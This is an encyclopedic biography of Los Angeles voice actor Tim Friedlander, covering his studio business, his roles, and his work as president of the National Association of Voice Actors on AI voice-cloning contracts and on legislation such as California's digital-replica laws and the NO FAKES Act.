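# Tim Friedlander: voice actor, co-founder and president of the National Association of Voice Actors

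## Career as a voice actor and studio owner

Tim Friedlander is a voice actor and recording studio owner in Los Angeles. People outside his trade know him mostly as president of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), which he co-founded in 2022, and as the voice actor whom reporters quote on AI copies of human voices. Before becoming president, he had spent twenty years in Los Angeles, where he first did voice work alongside a teaching career and later made his living from it. He had also built a small chain of studios that he rented to other actors.

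### The voice-over trade

Most working voice actors take several kinds of job. These include commercials, promos for a channel's or streaming service's own programmes, and narration for documentaries and reality series. In animation, the actors usually record first and the artists draw to the recording. In dubbing, the actor fits lines in another language to the mouth movements in an existing film or series. Games call for hundreds of short lines, which the software plays back according to what the player does.

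Voice actors also narrate corporate training, or "e-learning", such as the slides and videos that new employees click through. At least some actors have found this work plentiful. "There is so much e-learning work out there, it's crazy," the Michigan voice actor Anthony Gettig told the public radio station WMUK (2017), adding that he saw no other actor as a competitor, though this is one actor's impression from nearly a decade ago. VoicesUS's *Tim Friedlander*, a listing on a site where clients hire voice actors, advertises his e-learning work alongside commercials, promos, political ads, corporate narration, audiobooks, live event announcing and recorded company phone menus.

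Any of these jobs may be union or non-union. SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for screen actors, broadcasters and voice performers, covers voice work including animation, video games, audiobooks, podcasts, commercials and industrial films. On a union job, the producer has signed a contract that sets minimum pay and working conditions, and the union enforces it. On a non-union job, the actor agrees on terms directly with the client, perhaps with an agent's help, and has to pursue any breach alone.

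Voice cloning means using recordings of a person to make software that speaks new words in that person's voice. A synthetic voice is any computer-generated voice, whether or not it copies an identifiable person. Voice actors are more exposed to cloning than most people because they deliver clean recordings of one person speaking, which clients keep, usually along with the matching scripts.

### From music teaching to full-time voice work

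Much of the information about Friedlander's career comes from Friedlander himself, through interviews and conference speaker biographies. The fullest chronology is in Western Washington University's profile *Music alum Tim Friedlander is "hot on the mic"*, from about January 2021. He took his first voice lessons in 1996 as a music student there and graduated in 1998. He moved to Los Angeles in 2002, taught music for ten years, went back to university in 2014 and began working full time as a voice actor in 2016.

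Outside sources support the later part of this account. *Tim Friedlander*, a Boston University alumni class note, lists him in the class of 2016. The notes to *VOBS-Ep 118 Tim Friedlander 040918* (2018), an episode of Voice Over Body Shop, an internet talk show for voice actors, give the degree as a master's in music education.

Sources disagree about when Friedlander moved to Los Angeles. *Tim Friedlander*, a user-edited encyclopedia entry on Anime News Network, gives the year as 2015, which is very probably wrong. In his VoicesUS listing, which seems to date from 2016 or 2017, Friedlander claims more than 14 years of recording and producing voice-over in the city, which suggests he was there by around 2002. A later interview with the audio engineer who works as George the Tech also puts him in Los Angeles for over twenty years.

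Friedlander was in his early forties, twenty years past his first lesson, when voice work became his whole living, though it had been part of his living for much longer. The clients on the VoicesUS listing include Jeep, GM, Macy's, Calvin Klein and GE Transportation. One of his early jobs was reading General Electric repair manuals aloud. He also claims 35 documentary narrations for Visionary Entertainment. Most of this work is anonymous, and several of the jobs are corporate.

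Friedlander seems to have turned toward voice acting after winning an audition contest, the That's VoiceOver/CBS2 Audition Spotlight, in 2015 and narrating for television in 2016, the year he finished his master's degree. The contest win is reported in Sessionize's *Tim Friedlander*, a profile he wrote for a site that matches speakers with conferences. In 2018 he was still touring with The Urban Renewal Project, a soul and hip-hop big band of 12 to 16 players in which he plays guitar.

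### Roles large and small

Nearly all of Friedlander's biographies begin with the same credits: *Hunter x Hunter*, *One Punch Man* and Long Caster in *Ace Combat 7*. The first two are among the best-known Japanese animated series of recent decades. He was not a lead in either, though a reader could easily assume he was.

Under the name Jay Allen White, Friedlander had a short supporting role in the English dub of *Hunter x Hunter* as Tsezguerra, a veteran treasure hunter who is important in one storyline. Anime News Network lists nine episodes for the part, out of the series' 148. He had smaller parts in *One Punch Man*, voicing Blam-Blam and Hellfire Flame in the second season and Hellfire Flame again in the third.

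*Record of Ragnarok*, a Netflix series in which gods and famous humans fight duels over the survival of mankind, gave him steadier work. He voices Ares, the Greek god of war, in English in all three seasons, and IMDb's *Tim Friedlander* also lists him in the part. Ares watches the tournament from the stands and does not fight in it. He often pretends to understand moves that Hermes, the gods' herald, then has to explain. Because Ares appears no matter who is fighting, this is a recurring role of moderate size.

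Friedlander's most widely heard role of any length is probably Long Caster, an air controller in *Ace Combat 7: Skies Unknown*, a combat flying game that Bandai Namco released in January 2019. The fan-made cast list on Dubbing Wikia credits him in the part. The character, present only as a voice, watches the battle on radar from a large aircraft and directs the fighter pilots by radio. According to Ace Combat Wiki's *Long Range Strategic Strike Group*, he controls the unit in which the player leads a squadron, so his orders and warnings make up much of the radio traffic the player hears after joining it.

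IMDb credits Friedlander as Daigo Dojima, a gangster, in three of Sega's *Like a Dragon* games, released in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Sports Illustrated's *Like a Dragon Infinite Wealth English voice cast* lists him in the main supporting cast of the 2024 game, though as "Time Friendlander", and some other cast lists name a different actor, Roger Craig Smith. Friedlander also claims the part in his 2025 speaker biography for VO Atlanta, a voice-over conference. The credit is most likely right, since two cast lists and his own account agree.

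Friedlander has also had smaller roles, including a police officer in the 2023 *Rurouni Kenshin*, "additional voices" in a *Final Fantasy VII* game, and a character called Navn in the English dub of the Norwegian series *Beforeigners*. Boston University's class note says audiences could also hear him in the film *Blue Beetle*, but doesn't name his character.

His non-fiction work is harder to check. IMDb credits him as narrator of *ToyMakerz*, a television series that began in 2016, and in 2018 he was the voice of the streaming service Motor Trend On Demand. He also often mentions narrating *Evil Genius*, an eight-part History Channel series from 2016 about ingenious crimes (Netflix later used the same title for an unrelated documentary), and announcing for the Professional Bull Riders on CBS. Both claims come from his own biographies. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since television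 promos seldom credit the announcer and a missing credit proves little, but the evidence for them is weaker than for his roles as Ares and Long Caster.

Friedlander won Voice Arts Awards from the Society of Voice Arts and Sciences (SOVAS) in 2018 and 2023. In 2018, he and Carson Beck won for best production in radio imaging, the short branded pieces that a station plays between programmes, according to *Tim Friedlander*, an event biography that seems to date from about 2021. At the end of 2023, he won for the year's outstanding political announcement in the attack ad category. Boston University's note gives the category in full, while the VO Atlanta biography uses the broader-sounding "Best Political Voice Over".

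That same text lists eight SOVAS nominations since 2016. The Sessionize profile, which mentions the NAVA presidency and so dates from 2022 or later, lists twelve. The simplest explanation is that he received four more in between. IMDb's own tally is two wins and five nominations, although the same page reproduces his biography with the figure of twelve. The two wins are consistent with awards in 2018 and 2023. IMDb may be missing some nominations, and Friedlander is the only source for the higher totals.

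### soundBOX:LA

Like many musicians of his generation, Friedlander had a home studio before he had a business. In an interview with George the Tech, he traces his career from that studio, through the change to digital recording, to soundBOX:LA, the company he founded in Hollywood. By his account, he never had a plan, and the company grew because he kept supplying what the actors around him lacked.

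In April 2018 soundBOX:LA was a single "boutique" studio. By about the start of 2021 it had grown to five or six. The Western Washington University profile lists six studios, five in the Los Angeles area and one in Colorado, while the event biography from about the same time lists five in total across Los Angeles and southern Colorado. A studio may have opened or closed between the two, or someone may have added the Colorado studio to a total that already included it.

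The studio's basic offering was a quiet room with a good microphone and someone who knew how to use it. Many voice actors record at home, but noise from neighbours, lawnmowers and children can disrupt a session, and a client paying for a national campaign may not want to take that risk. Friedlander talks with George the Tech about both the need for a distraction-free space and the actor's comfort.

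The studio also sold live audio connections. Friedlander's own room has ISDN, a type of digital telephone line that broadcasters adopted decades ago, and ipDTL and Source-Connect, which do a similar job over the internet. All three carry broadcast-quality sound live between distant places, so a director in New York can coach an actor in Hollywood line by line while an engineer records. soundBOX also offered "voice-bridging", which connected two places that used different systems.

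soundBOX also acted as a SAG-AFTRA signatory, a company that has signed the union's contract. A small producer who has not signed the contract but wants to hire a union actor for one job can run the job through a signatory, which takes on the employer's duties: paying at least the union minimum, making the required benefit contributions and filing the forms.

soundBOX's services were well suited to the pandemic, which closed film sets in 2020. Voice actors could keep working from home, unlike camera crews, because they needed only a microphone, a quiet space and a link to the director. Keythe Farley, who chaired the union's national voiceover committee, told members that June that Disney Animation was "still cranking" and that the video game department at Warner Bros. was busier than ever, according to SAG-AFTRA. Actors who had always driven to a studio now needed to work remotely, and producers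 needed someone to keep the connection stable. soundBOX had been handling both for years. Friedlander's publicity claims thousands of hours of remote and bridged sessions in the first year or so. No outside figure confirms the number, and it is unclear how much of the growth after 2018 came before the pandemic and how much came from it.

By 2022, Friedlander was also co-owner and editor of *The Voice Over Resource Guide*, a trade directory that has appeared since 1988 and is now online. According to Voice Actor Websites, it covers the whole United States and lists studios, casting services, talent agencies, coaches, demo producers and conferences, along with information on rates. Friedlander had a commercial interest in the guide because it lists businesses like his, but the role also made keeping track of who was working in voice-over, and at what prices, part of his job.

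Few voice actors have held so many different roles in the industry. Friedlander is credited as an additional recordist, an engineering job, on the English version of *Lupin the 3rd*, and as casting director on *Will: Follow the Light* (2026). His SOVAS nominations include the demo production category. A demo is the short reel that an actor sends to agents and clients, and its producer normally chooses the scripts, directs the performance and mixes the sound. Friedlander had signed contracts drafted by other people as a performer, and as a signatory he was also responsible for other actors' pay under a union contract. His engineering work taught him that the complete recording, including unused takes, stays on a studio's drive after the actor leaves, until someone sends it to the client or deletes it.

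## Founding NAVA and becoming its spokesperson

### From health insurance to AI

Friedlander and the voice actor Carin Gilfry founded NAVA in 2022, at first mainly to provide health insurance. Reynolds, in *AI can clone our human voices*, a 2023 report for the Los Angeles radio station KCRW, describes NAVA as a project to get voice actors insured that became involved in the argument about AI within its first year.

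Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, but most voice actors don't have an employer. Union actors can earn credits towards the SAG-AFTRA health plan by working under union contracts. Non-union actors have to buy their own cover, according to Backstage's *Union vs. Nonunion Voiceover Work*. In *NAVA health insurance*, an article on the casting site Voice123, co-founder Gilfry recalls paying $24,000 a year to insure herself and her daughter, and Friedlander says he had no insurance while he was an independent music teacher. The two had already worked together on a pandemic relief fund, which raised almost $40,000 to help freelancers with groceries and electricity bills. The death of Brad Venable, who was popular in the voice-over community, was another motive for founding NAVA, according to Temple of Geek's *The National Association of Voice Actors First Annual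 Gala Raises Nearly $60,000*.

NAVA opened membership on 14 November 2022 at $120 a year. In its announcement, NAVA (2022) offered members a choice of four health plans, with cover starting in 2023, and Friedlander said the work had taken almost two years. NAVA says it was the first voice-over association to offer nationwide group cover. In the same announcement, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out, NAVA also promised education on AI and synthetic voices.

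NAVA's page of officers lists Gilfry as co-founder and vice president, and she has spoken for the association alongside Friedlander in the press and in Washington. But reporters often call Friedlander NAVA's founder, and NAVA's press releases sometimes do too.

### An association, not a union

NAVA is a professional association. It offers access to group health plans, runs classes, reviews contracts and lobbies lawmakers, and it publishes a free AI rider, a contract addendum that bars a client from using a job's recordings to train AI or make a synthetic voice. It does not bargain with employers or enforce contracts, which are SAG-AFTRA's main jobs. Nor does it set pay. On its NAVA's *Rates* page it refers union actors to SAG-AFTRA's rates and everyone else to a guide from the Global Voice Acting Academy, a training company. (There may be a legal reason for this as well: American antitrust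 law restricts self-employed people from agreeing on prices together, while unions have an exemption.)

NAVA gives union and non-union actors different advice about AI clauses. NAVA's *Synthetic/AI Voices* tells union actors who find a phrase such as "digital double" in a contract to take the job anyway and report the clause to SAG-AFTRA, which will strike it out afterwards: "Let the Union be the enforcer." A non-union actor has to get the clause removed before signing, through an agent or lawyer or by talking to the client, and should attach the rider. Gilfry said in Casting Networks' *NAVA Founders and Voice Actors Tim Friedlander and Carin Gilfry Discuss AI* (2025) that if the client then breaks the agreement, "you have to take them to court yourself".

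This is a serious limit because most voice actors are non-union, according to NAVA's own survey. NAVA can enforce the least for these actors, who need it most. A legal defence fund helps somewhat by paying for contract reviews and for consultations with actors who think someone has stolen their voice. But a union contract does nothing for an actor on a non-union job, and before NAVA no national body offered these actors even this much.

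NAVA and SAG-AFTRA get on well. Gilfry says a union contract is probably the safest way to work. NAVA accepts members regardless of union status, and its executive board includes union members, non-union actors and "fi-core" actors, who pay the union for its bargaining but give up full membership and can take non-union jobs. Zeke Alton, a NAVA board member, has also served on SAG-AFTRA's negotiating committee. The two organisations ran panels on AI at the San Diego and New York comic conventions in 2023. Gizmodo reported that at the New York panel Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that collective bargaining was the best immediate protection for performers. Friedlander told Casting Networks that SAG-AFTRA wrote California's two 2024 laws on digital copies of performers and that NAVA joined the effort late.

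### Money and members

Two legal entities share the NAVA name. NAVA's *Advocacy* page describes the association as a 501(c)(6), the tax category for trade associations, which can lobby freely in their members' interest. The NAVA Foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts, but the law limits how much it can lobby. The foundation, also called the Brad Venable Fund, gives scholarships and equipment to struggling voice actors. Friedlander is president of both organizations, and Gilfry is vice president of both.

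The best financial figures are for the foundation. In 2023 it took in $241,860, spent $209,201 and finished the year with $66,894 in assets, according to Cause IQ's *National Association of Voice Actors Foundation*, which draws on the foundation's tax filing. It had no employees, but it paid Friedlander $11,000 and the secretary, Matthew Parham, $15,000. Gilfry received nothing.

The association's officers told Temple of Geek that membership fees brought in close to $80,000 in the first year, which fell short of running costs by six figures. At $120 each, $80,000 in fees comes to fewer than 700 members. A first benefit gala in December 2023 raised almost $60,000 for the foundation, which a single contested lawsuit could easily use up.

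Dues have since risen to $175. In *Become a Member*, NAVA asks applicants for three to five pieces of evidence of professional work in the past year, and a website or a profile on a casting site counts as one. It mentions members in nine countries but gives no total. SAG-AFTRA has more than 160,000 members, though most are not mainly voice actors. So when Friedlander speaks for voice actors as a whole, he is speaking for many people who have never joined NAVA.

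### How reporters came to call him

Early in 2023, NAVA published an open letter with the Vocal Variants, a group of fourteen union and non-union actors that included Friedlander and Gilfry. The letter warned actors against any contract that lets a producer use their voice forever and in every medium, including those not yet invented. The Trichordist, a blog about artists' rights, shared the letter with musicians that February in a post titled *National Association of Voice Actors* (2023).

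A statement Friedlander made that same month turned him into a regular press source. Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice's technology site Motherboard, was looking into contracts that give clients the right to clone an actor's voice. Friedlander told him by email that such clauses were now "very prevalent". He said many actors may have signed one without noticing, because the wording can be confusing. Some clauses in contracts for ordinary recording jobs gave away the right to train AI on the recordings for no extra pay. He added that some clients refused to hire actors who would not agree.

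It is hard to tell how common the clauses were. Friedlander gave no count, and SungWon Cho, a game and animation actor, told Cox he had not personally seen an increase but had heard of one from other actors. Two more actors talked mainly about what clients could do with the technology. Fryda Wolff feared that game studios would use her voice for extra performances without paying her or telling her agent. Sarah Elmaleh, one of the Vocal Variants, pointed out that a producer with a clone of an actor's voice can generate lines the actor would have refused to read. SAG-AFTRA told Cox that any such clause in a union performer's contract was void until the union had negotiated its terms, so the danger was greatest in non-union work. The article is good evidence that well-connected actors were worried and that at least some of these contracts existed. Friedlander's description of the clauses as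 "very prevalent" was an impression, though he was better placed than most to judge.

Friedlander also took a more moderate line than some of the other actors. He wrote that NAVA was "not anti-synthetic voices or anti-AI" and wanted actors to be paid fairly and have a say in the changes. Cho hoped synthetic voices would "just go away entirely". Mati Staniszewski, co-founder of the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, said actors would be able to license their voices to many projects at once and earn more, but Wolff dismissed this as "nonsense jargon".

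Fox News, Futurism's *Sharing Their Voice* and Digital Trends' *Voice actors seeing an increasing threat from AI* quickly repeated the phrase. All three trace back to the same email, though someone who read them all could easily take them for separate confirmations.

More interviews followed. Reynolds watched Friedlander direct Parham in a commercial at Friedlander's studio. In October 2023, Forbes published *Keep your paws off my voice* (Shrivastava, 2023), in which Friedlander traced the first influx of AI voices that actors noticed to Apple Books, which had launched computer-narrated audiobooks that January. Reporters probably kept coming back to him because SAG-AFTRA could tell them about union contracts, but they needed someone else for the rest of the trade. Friedlander was president of NAVA, had a studio and was willing to answer emails.

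### The Federal Trade Commission roundtable

On 4 October 2023 Friedlander spoke at an online roundtable on generative AI and creative work, organised by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC (2023) agenda lists him among twelve speakers, with novelists, illustrators, a fashion model advocate and Crabtree-Ireland. Each speaker had roughly five minutes for opening remarks before a twenty-minute discussion. AFM (2023), the musicians' union, also names him as a participant.

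Friedlander used his time at the roundtable to correct the idea that voice actors are famous. He said most are "blue collar, working class voice actors" who work more than 40 hours a week, and that over 60% live outside Los Angeles and New York. He added, "We're not anti-tech or anti-AI, as many have said before." The FTC opened its post about the event with that quote. The press paid him less attention, and VentureBeat's long article on the roundtable didn't quote him.

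NAVA's policy page lists the appearance as "Tim Friedlander testifies to the FTC (2024)". The year is wrong, and "testifies" is misleading because testimony normally means formal evidence, often under oath, at a hearing or trial. This was a webcast discussion. The agency's chair, Lina Khan, opened it by saying its purpose was "to hear directly from creators" (Khan, 2023, *Remarks of Chair Khan*). NAVA seems to use the word loosely, since it also files mentions of Friedlander in two US Copyright Office reports under "testimony".

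The roundtable led to a staff report, which the FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to publish. The report recorded the speakers' complaints about cloned voices and training without consent. The staff concluded that many of these problems lay outside the agency's jurisdiction, as the FTC acknowledged in its announcement, but they thought its existing powers could still help against unfair competition and deception.

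### Europe, the United Nations and the White House

Friedlander's biographies also say he has addressed more distant audiences, though the evidence for this is uneven. According to a Boston University alumni note, he helped write "the voice proposal" for the European Union's AI Act and presented it to both the EU and the FTC.

In August 2023 NAVA and United Voice Artists (UVA), a coalition of 35 voice actors' guilds, associations and unions, announced that they had submitted an amendment to the Act, according to Graphic Policy's *NAVA and UVA fight to protect actors with an amendment* (2023). They wanted a ban on creating or expanding databases of voices, stronger transparency rules and protection against unfair contracts. The Mary Sue's *International Voice Actor Groups Tell the EU How To Fix AI Laws* (2023) prints the contract provisions, under which an unfair term would not bind the other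 party if an AI company had imposed it without negotiation. Unfair terms would include unlimited rights to use someone's data and permission to create a synthetic voice without the person's explicit, informed consent. The company would have to prove that it had not imposed the term.

Friedlander's own role in this is less clear. The Austrian association VOICE (2023) published nearly the same announcement in German, with its own name in place of NAVA's, so the member groups were evidently sharing one text. He may well have helped draft the proposal, but the only source for this is the alumni note, and graduates usually supply such notes themselves. The note probably also conflates two events, since the FTC has no role in European legislation.

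NAVA's membership in the coalition is well documented, including in *Don't steal our voices* (2023), an AFP report published by The Jakarta Post. The claim that Friedlander helped found UVA comes from the biography on the FTC's event page. He has at least followed European developments closely. In *Navigating the Future of AI in Voice Acting Contracts*, an article from the dubbing company VSI, he explains how PASAVE, a Spanish alliance of voice actors' groups, began with a single AI clause for contracts and ended up with four versions.

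The claim with the least support is that Friedlander has presented to the United Nations. It appears in his speaker biography for Televerse, a television festival, and NAVA's 2026 company description for VO Atlanta says the same of the organization. Neither gives a date, a subject or the UN body involved, and no independent account of the talk has turned up.

The Televerse biography also places him at a White House "AI Summit on Deepfakes" hosted by the "NSA". A meeting like this did take place in early 2024. In CyberScoop's *White House ramping up efforts to combat deepfakes*, a White House official confirmed a closed discussion of voice cloning and AI robocalls, and the researcher sarahblondon wrote about attending in *White House visit*. Neither source mentions Friedlander. His attendance is quite plausible given the subject, but only he reports it. "NSA" would normally mean the National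 Security Agency, but the official who spoke publicly about the meeting was Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security advisor, so the name may be a mistaken reference to the advisor's office.

In *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting* (Fox, 2026), Friedlander says newer associations have looked to NAVA's framework "as inspiration", and he points to COMET in Australia and TSAVA in New Zealand. Only those groups could confirm how much they took from NAVA. LAVA, the Latin American Association of Voice Actors, operates as a committee within NAVA, which sells a joint membership for $199. Several of the European groups in UVA are unions or guilds that bargain for their members, which NAVA has never been able to do.

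## Consent, control and compensation in contracts and law

### The three conditions

NAVA asks three things of anyone who uses a person's voice with AI: consent, control and compensation. Its fAIr Voices campaign is built around them. The clearest definitions are Gilfry's, from the January 2025 interview that she and Friedlander gave to Casting Networks. Consent means a company needs a person's permission before using their voice or likeness for AI. Control means someone who has agreed to a synthetic version of themselves still decides, "to a certain extent", what it does. Compensation means a company making money from the copy pays the person fairly. Gilfry said pay was still "kind of the Wild West", with no set rates. She considered a deal fair if both sides wanted it and neither took advantage of the other.

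A deal can meet one condition and fail another. Suppose a narrator signs a clear contract that lets a company clone her voice for any purpose in return for a generous fee. She has consented and been paid, but she has no control, and she may later hear her voice endorsing a politician she dislikes. If she approves every script but gets nothing beyond her original session fee, she has control without compensation. A company could also compensate actors without their consent, by cloning them from old recordings without asking and then sending each of them a cheque. The worst of the unnoticed, unpaid cloning clauses that Friedlander described to Motherboard in 2023 arguably failed all three conditions.

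NAVA advises actors to write the conditions into their contracts. The contract should name each medium, such as text-to-speech, phone menus or commercials, and set pay for each, so that a client can't use a voice made for narration in a commercial without paying for that use. It should also give start and end dates and state whether the actor can still work for the client's competitors, how the client will store the voice, and who else can access it. Friedlander told Butera (2025), in *NAVA Founders and Voice Actors Tim Friedlander and Carin Gilfry*, that actors should replace "in perpetuity" with a limit, such as five or ten years, wherever they can.

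Control seems harder to secure than consent or compensation. An actor can read a contract before signing it and check that a payment has arrived, but has little way of knowing what a company is doing with a clone of their voice three years later.

### Sound files and voice prints

In the Copyright Alliance's *Community Partner Spotlight*, an interview that quotes no individual, NAVA distinguishes a sound file from the voice print in it, meaning the characteristics that identify the speaker. Copyright covers recordings, not the sound of a person's voice, and the copyright in a video game's recordings usually belongs to the game company. When someone scrapes an actor's lines from a game and clones them, it is therefore up to the company, not the actor, to demand their removal. Actors have somewhat more protection for files they record at home.

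The hard case is LibriVox, a website where volunteers read old books aloud and put the recordings in the public domain, so anyone may copy, edit or sell them. NAVA says many AI companies have used these recordings to train their foundational models, the large general systems on which they build particular voices. In its view, the readers did not give away their voice prints with the sound files, so a company still needs a reader's explicit consent to make a synthetic version of their voice.

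Volunteers who give up all rights in a recording have arguably accepted uses of the file that nobody can foresee. But many recorded their books before cloning was practical, and letting strangers copy a reading of a Dickens novel is not obviously the same as letting them make the reader say something else. NAVA's argument is strong when a company clones one particular reader, but weaker for a general model that learns from thousands of readers how English sounds and can't imitate any one of them on request. NAVA's rule requires consent whenever someone creates "a synthetic version of a human being", which doesn't clearly cover the general model, though NAVA plainly dislikes that too.

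The distinction also has little legal force in the United States. NAVA says many countries treat a voice print as sensitive biometric data, but American federal law does not protect it.

### The AI rider

NAVA's AI rider adds this distinction to contracts for ordinary jobs. The client gets the recordings for that job but no right to clone the voice in them. The first version dates from early 2023, and NAVA released version 4.0 in English and Spanish in July 2025. The actor fills in the details, signs the rider and sends it to the production company, which has to sign and return it. Actors can also adapt it for on-camera work.

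Friedlander told Casting Networks that a lawyer and a contract specialist wrote the rider to be "as airtight as any contract can be". Gilfry said companies had adopted it easily, and that a couple had sent it to her before she could send it to them. NAVA told the Copyright Alliance that actors had used it "successfully hundreds of times". "Successfully" presumably means that the client signed, which is easier than getting a court to enforce the terms. Hundreds of uses is also few in a trade where one busy actor may do hundreds of jobs a year.

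The rider's main weakness is that actors on non-union jobs have to enforce it alone. Gilfry told Butera that SAG-AFTRA would step in even for a performer who had never joined, as long as a union contract covered the job. Without one, the actor must show that a particular recording went into a particular model, which is hard to prove from outside the company. Like other contracts, the rider also generally binds only the people who sign it.

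That last limit is why Friedlander objects to "training only" jobs. Some clients now reassure actors that an AI job is safe because the recordings are only for training or internal use. Friedlander answers that nobody can trace an audio file once the actor has sent it. Someone may buy the company, the company may sell the data, or a thief may take it, and the new holder has made the actor no promises. The recording can therefore end up in a clone even if the client is honest. He recommends NAVA's list of 13 questions for any company whose job involves AI, since many actors and agents don't know what to ask when a job description uses a term like "machine learning". He also thinks new actors should turn down work that makes them uneasy, because a bad contract can now do lasting damage to a career. This is sound advice but hard to follow for an actor who needs the money, as Friedlander partly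 admits when he talks about the "desperation" of a slow period.

### Licensing a clone

People disagree about whether a licensed clone is a good deal for an actor, even with consent, control and compensation. Staniszewski, the ElevenLabs co-founder who promised actors extra income from many projects at once, also said that a few dozen actors had already contacted the company to express interest. Wolff replied in *Motherboard* that actors did not want to license their voices, and suggested asking musicians how well they had done from streaming royalties.

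Wolff was wrong about actors in general if dozens were volunteering, but her comparison with streaming deserves to be taken seriously. An actor who alone could do unlimited jobs at once would be better off, but if every actor can, the supply of voices is practically unlimited and the price of each job is likely to fall unless actors can insist on a minimum rate. Non-union actors have no organization to set one. Actors with famous voices might still do well.

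Friedlander takes a position between the two. He accepts licensed clones if the actor has given informed consent, knows the uses and gets paid, but he holds companies to a strict standard. When Butera asked in January 2025 whether there were any ethical AI companies actors should know about, Friedlander said there were none on the market. He then recommended Ethovox, which was about to launch, because it was building its foundational model from scratch with the actors' informed consent. He said other companies often started from models built on scraped or public-domain recordings, so even a clone whose actor was properly paid relied on the voices of people who had never agreed.

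Ethovox signed an agreement with SAG-AFTRA shortly after the interview, joining Narrativ and Replica Studios. Gilfry considered those agreements a very good step but said she did not know how Narrativ and Replica had built their underlying models. Friedlander's endorsement of Ethovox deserves some caution because he was judging a product that was not yet on sale, largely by the company's intentions. He also had a connection to the company through Cissy Jones, a voice actor with a role at Ethovox who belonged to NAVA's AI team along with him and Gilfry. The connection does not make his endorsement wrong, but neither he nor Gilfry mentioned it in the published interview.

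### California's 2024 laws

Unlike a contract rider, a law can bind people who never signed anything. In 2024, California passed two laws on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Friedlander says NAVA contributed the voice actor's point of view to these two SAG-AFTRA bills late in the process.

AB 1836 now requires producers to get the estate's consent to use a replica of a deceased performer, and it removed earlier exemptions for film and television. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office (2024) confirms that SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill.

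AB 2602 matters more to working voice actors. It applies to contracts that let a client use a replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary, such a clause is valid only if it describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and a lawyer or union represented the performer. But the statute itself, section 927 of the state's Labor Code, appears to void a clause only when both safeguards are missing.

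Friedlander told Casting Networks that companies used to ask for all rights because they didn't yet know how they would use a voice, and that this "can't happen anymore". They would have to ask for a specific use, such as a particular audiobook on particular platforms. On the narrower reading of the law, this is too optimistic, because an actor with a lawyer or a union could still end up with a vague clause. But the law does protect non-union actors without lawyers, whom NAVA otherwise finds hardest to help. Friedlander said actors would have to invoke the law themselves by pointing clients to it. He expected it to matter well beyond California because several major AI companies are there.

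Friedlander also said NAVA had supported SB 1047, a California bill mainly about the safety of the largest AI models rather than voice cloning. He liked its transparency and enforcement provisions but had always thought it unlikely to become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### The NO FAKES Act

Among federal bills, NAVA has pushed hardest for the NO FAKES Act, which would give every person rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Americans currently rely on the right of publicity, which varies by state and lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. Gilfry pointed out that celebrities tend to do better under these laws than other people, and that voice actors' position is unclear because the public may know their voices without knowing who they are.

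Friedlander, who has lobbied for the bill in Washington with Gilfry and Matthew Parham, found support in both parties. He worried that by the time Congress passed a law, its terminology might no longer fit the technology. Gilfry's answer was to protect the person instead of regulating a type of software, so that the law would still apply to something like a hologram that nobody has invented yet. This is a good reason to prefer a broad right, but its breadth also worries the bill's critics.

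The 2026 version of the bill would require platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work. Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) have argued that platforms facing such penalties will delete anything doubtful, including parody, criticism and news. Earlier versions of the bill exempted such uses, but an exemption helps a satirist only if somebody at the platform applies it, and deleting the clip takes less work and carries less risk. This objection applies most strongly to the takedown rules and much less to the case that concerns NAVA most, in which a company clones a working actor's voice to avoid hiring an actor.

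Another difficulty, closer to Friedlander's own concerns, is that people can sign away a right that they can license. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman, who writes that aspiring actors, musicians and models "routinely sign predatory blanket, long-term" assignments of their publicity rights to get work or representation. A federal right without limits on contracts could make those assignments more valuable to the companies that hold them. Friedlander expects NO FAKES to prohibit perpetual contracts for AI voices, which may be as important to non-union actors as the right itself.

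NAVA endorsed the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act and then the 2026 revision. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the revised bill on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). In mid-July it was before the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). The House would also have to pass it.

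### Training data and the states

NAVA is a co-sponsor of AB 412, a California bill that would make AI developers tell copyright owners how their material was used in training. Legislators held the bill over from 2025 to 2026, Mullin (2025) wrote for the EFF in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*. On 8 June 2026 it passed a Senate committee by 6 votes to 2 and went to the Judiciary Committee, Our Weekly reported. In *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026) argued that developers could not practically identify every copyrighted work in their training data.

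Even if they could, the bill would help voice actors less than NAVA's enthusiasm for it implies. It would serve copyright owners, and NAVA itself says most voice actors don't own the copyright in their performances. A game company could find out that an AI developer had trained on its dialogue, but the actors who spoke the lines would have no right to ask. Actors who own their home recordings would benefit directly. The federal TRAIN Act, which NAVA (2025) endorsed that July, also covers disclosure of copyrighted training material, so it has much the same limitation.

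In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. NAVA (2025) "unequivocally" opposed it, arguing that states could act faster than Congress and that voice actors were already losing work. NAVA had practical reasons for this view, since the AI laws it could cite were state laws and its federal bills were still pending. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and California enacted another AI law nine months later.

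### SB 1050

The new law, SB 1050, covers synthetic performers, which are realistic AI-made figures or voices that are not recognizable as any real person. The three conditions apply when somebody wants to copy a real person's voice, so they don't cover synthetic performers, for whom there is no one to ask or pay. Advertisers may use synthetic performers but must clearly disclose any that feature prominently. According to Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, "prominently" includes off-camera narration, which is a large part of commercial voice actors' work.

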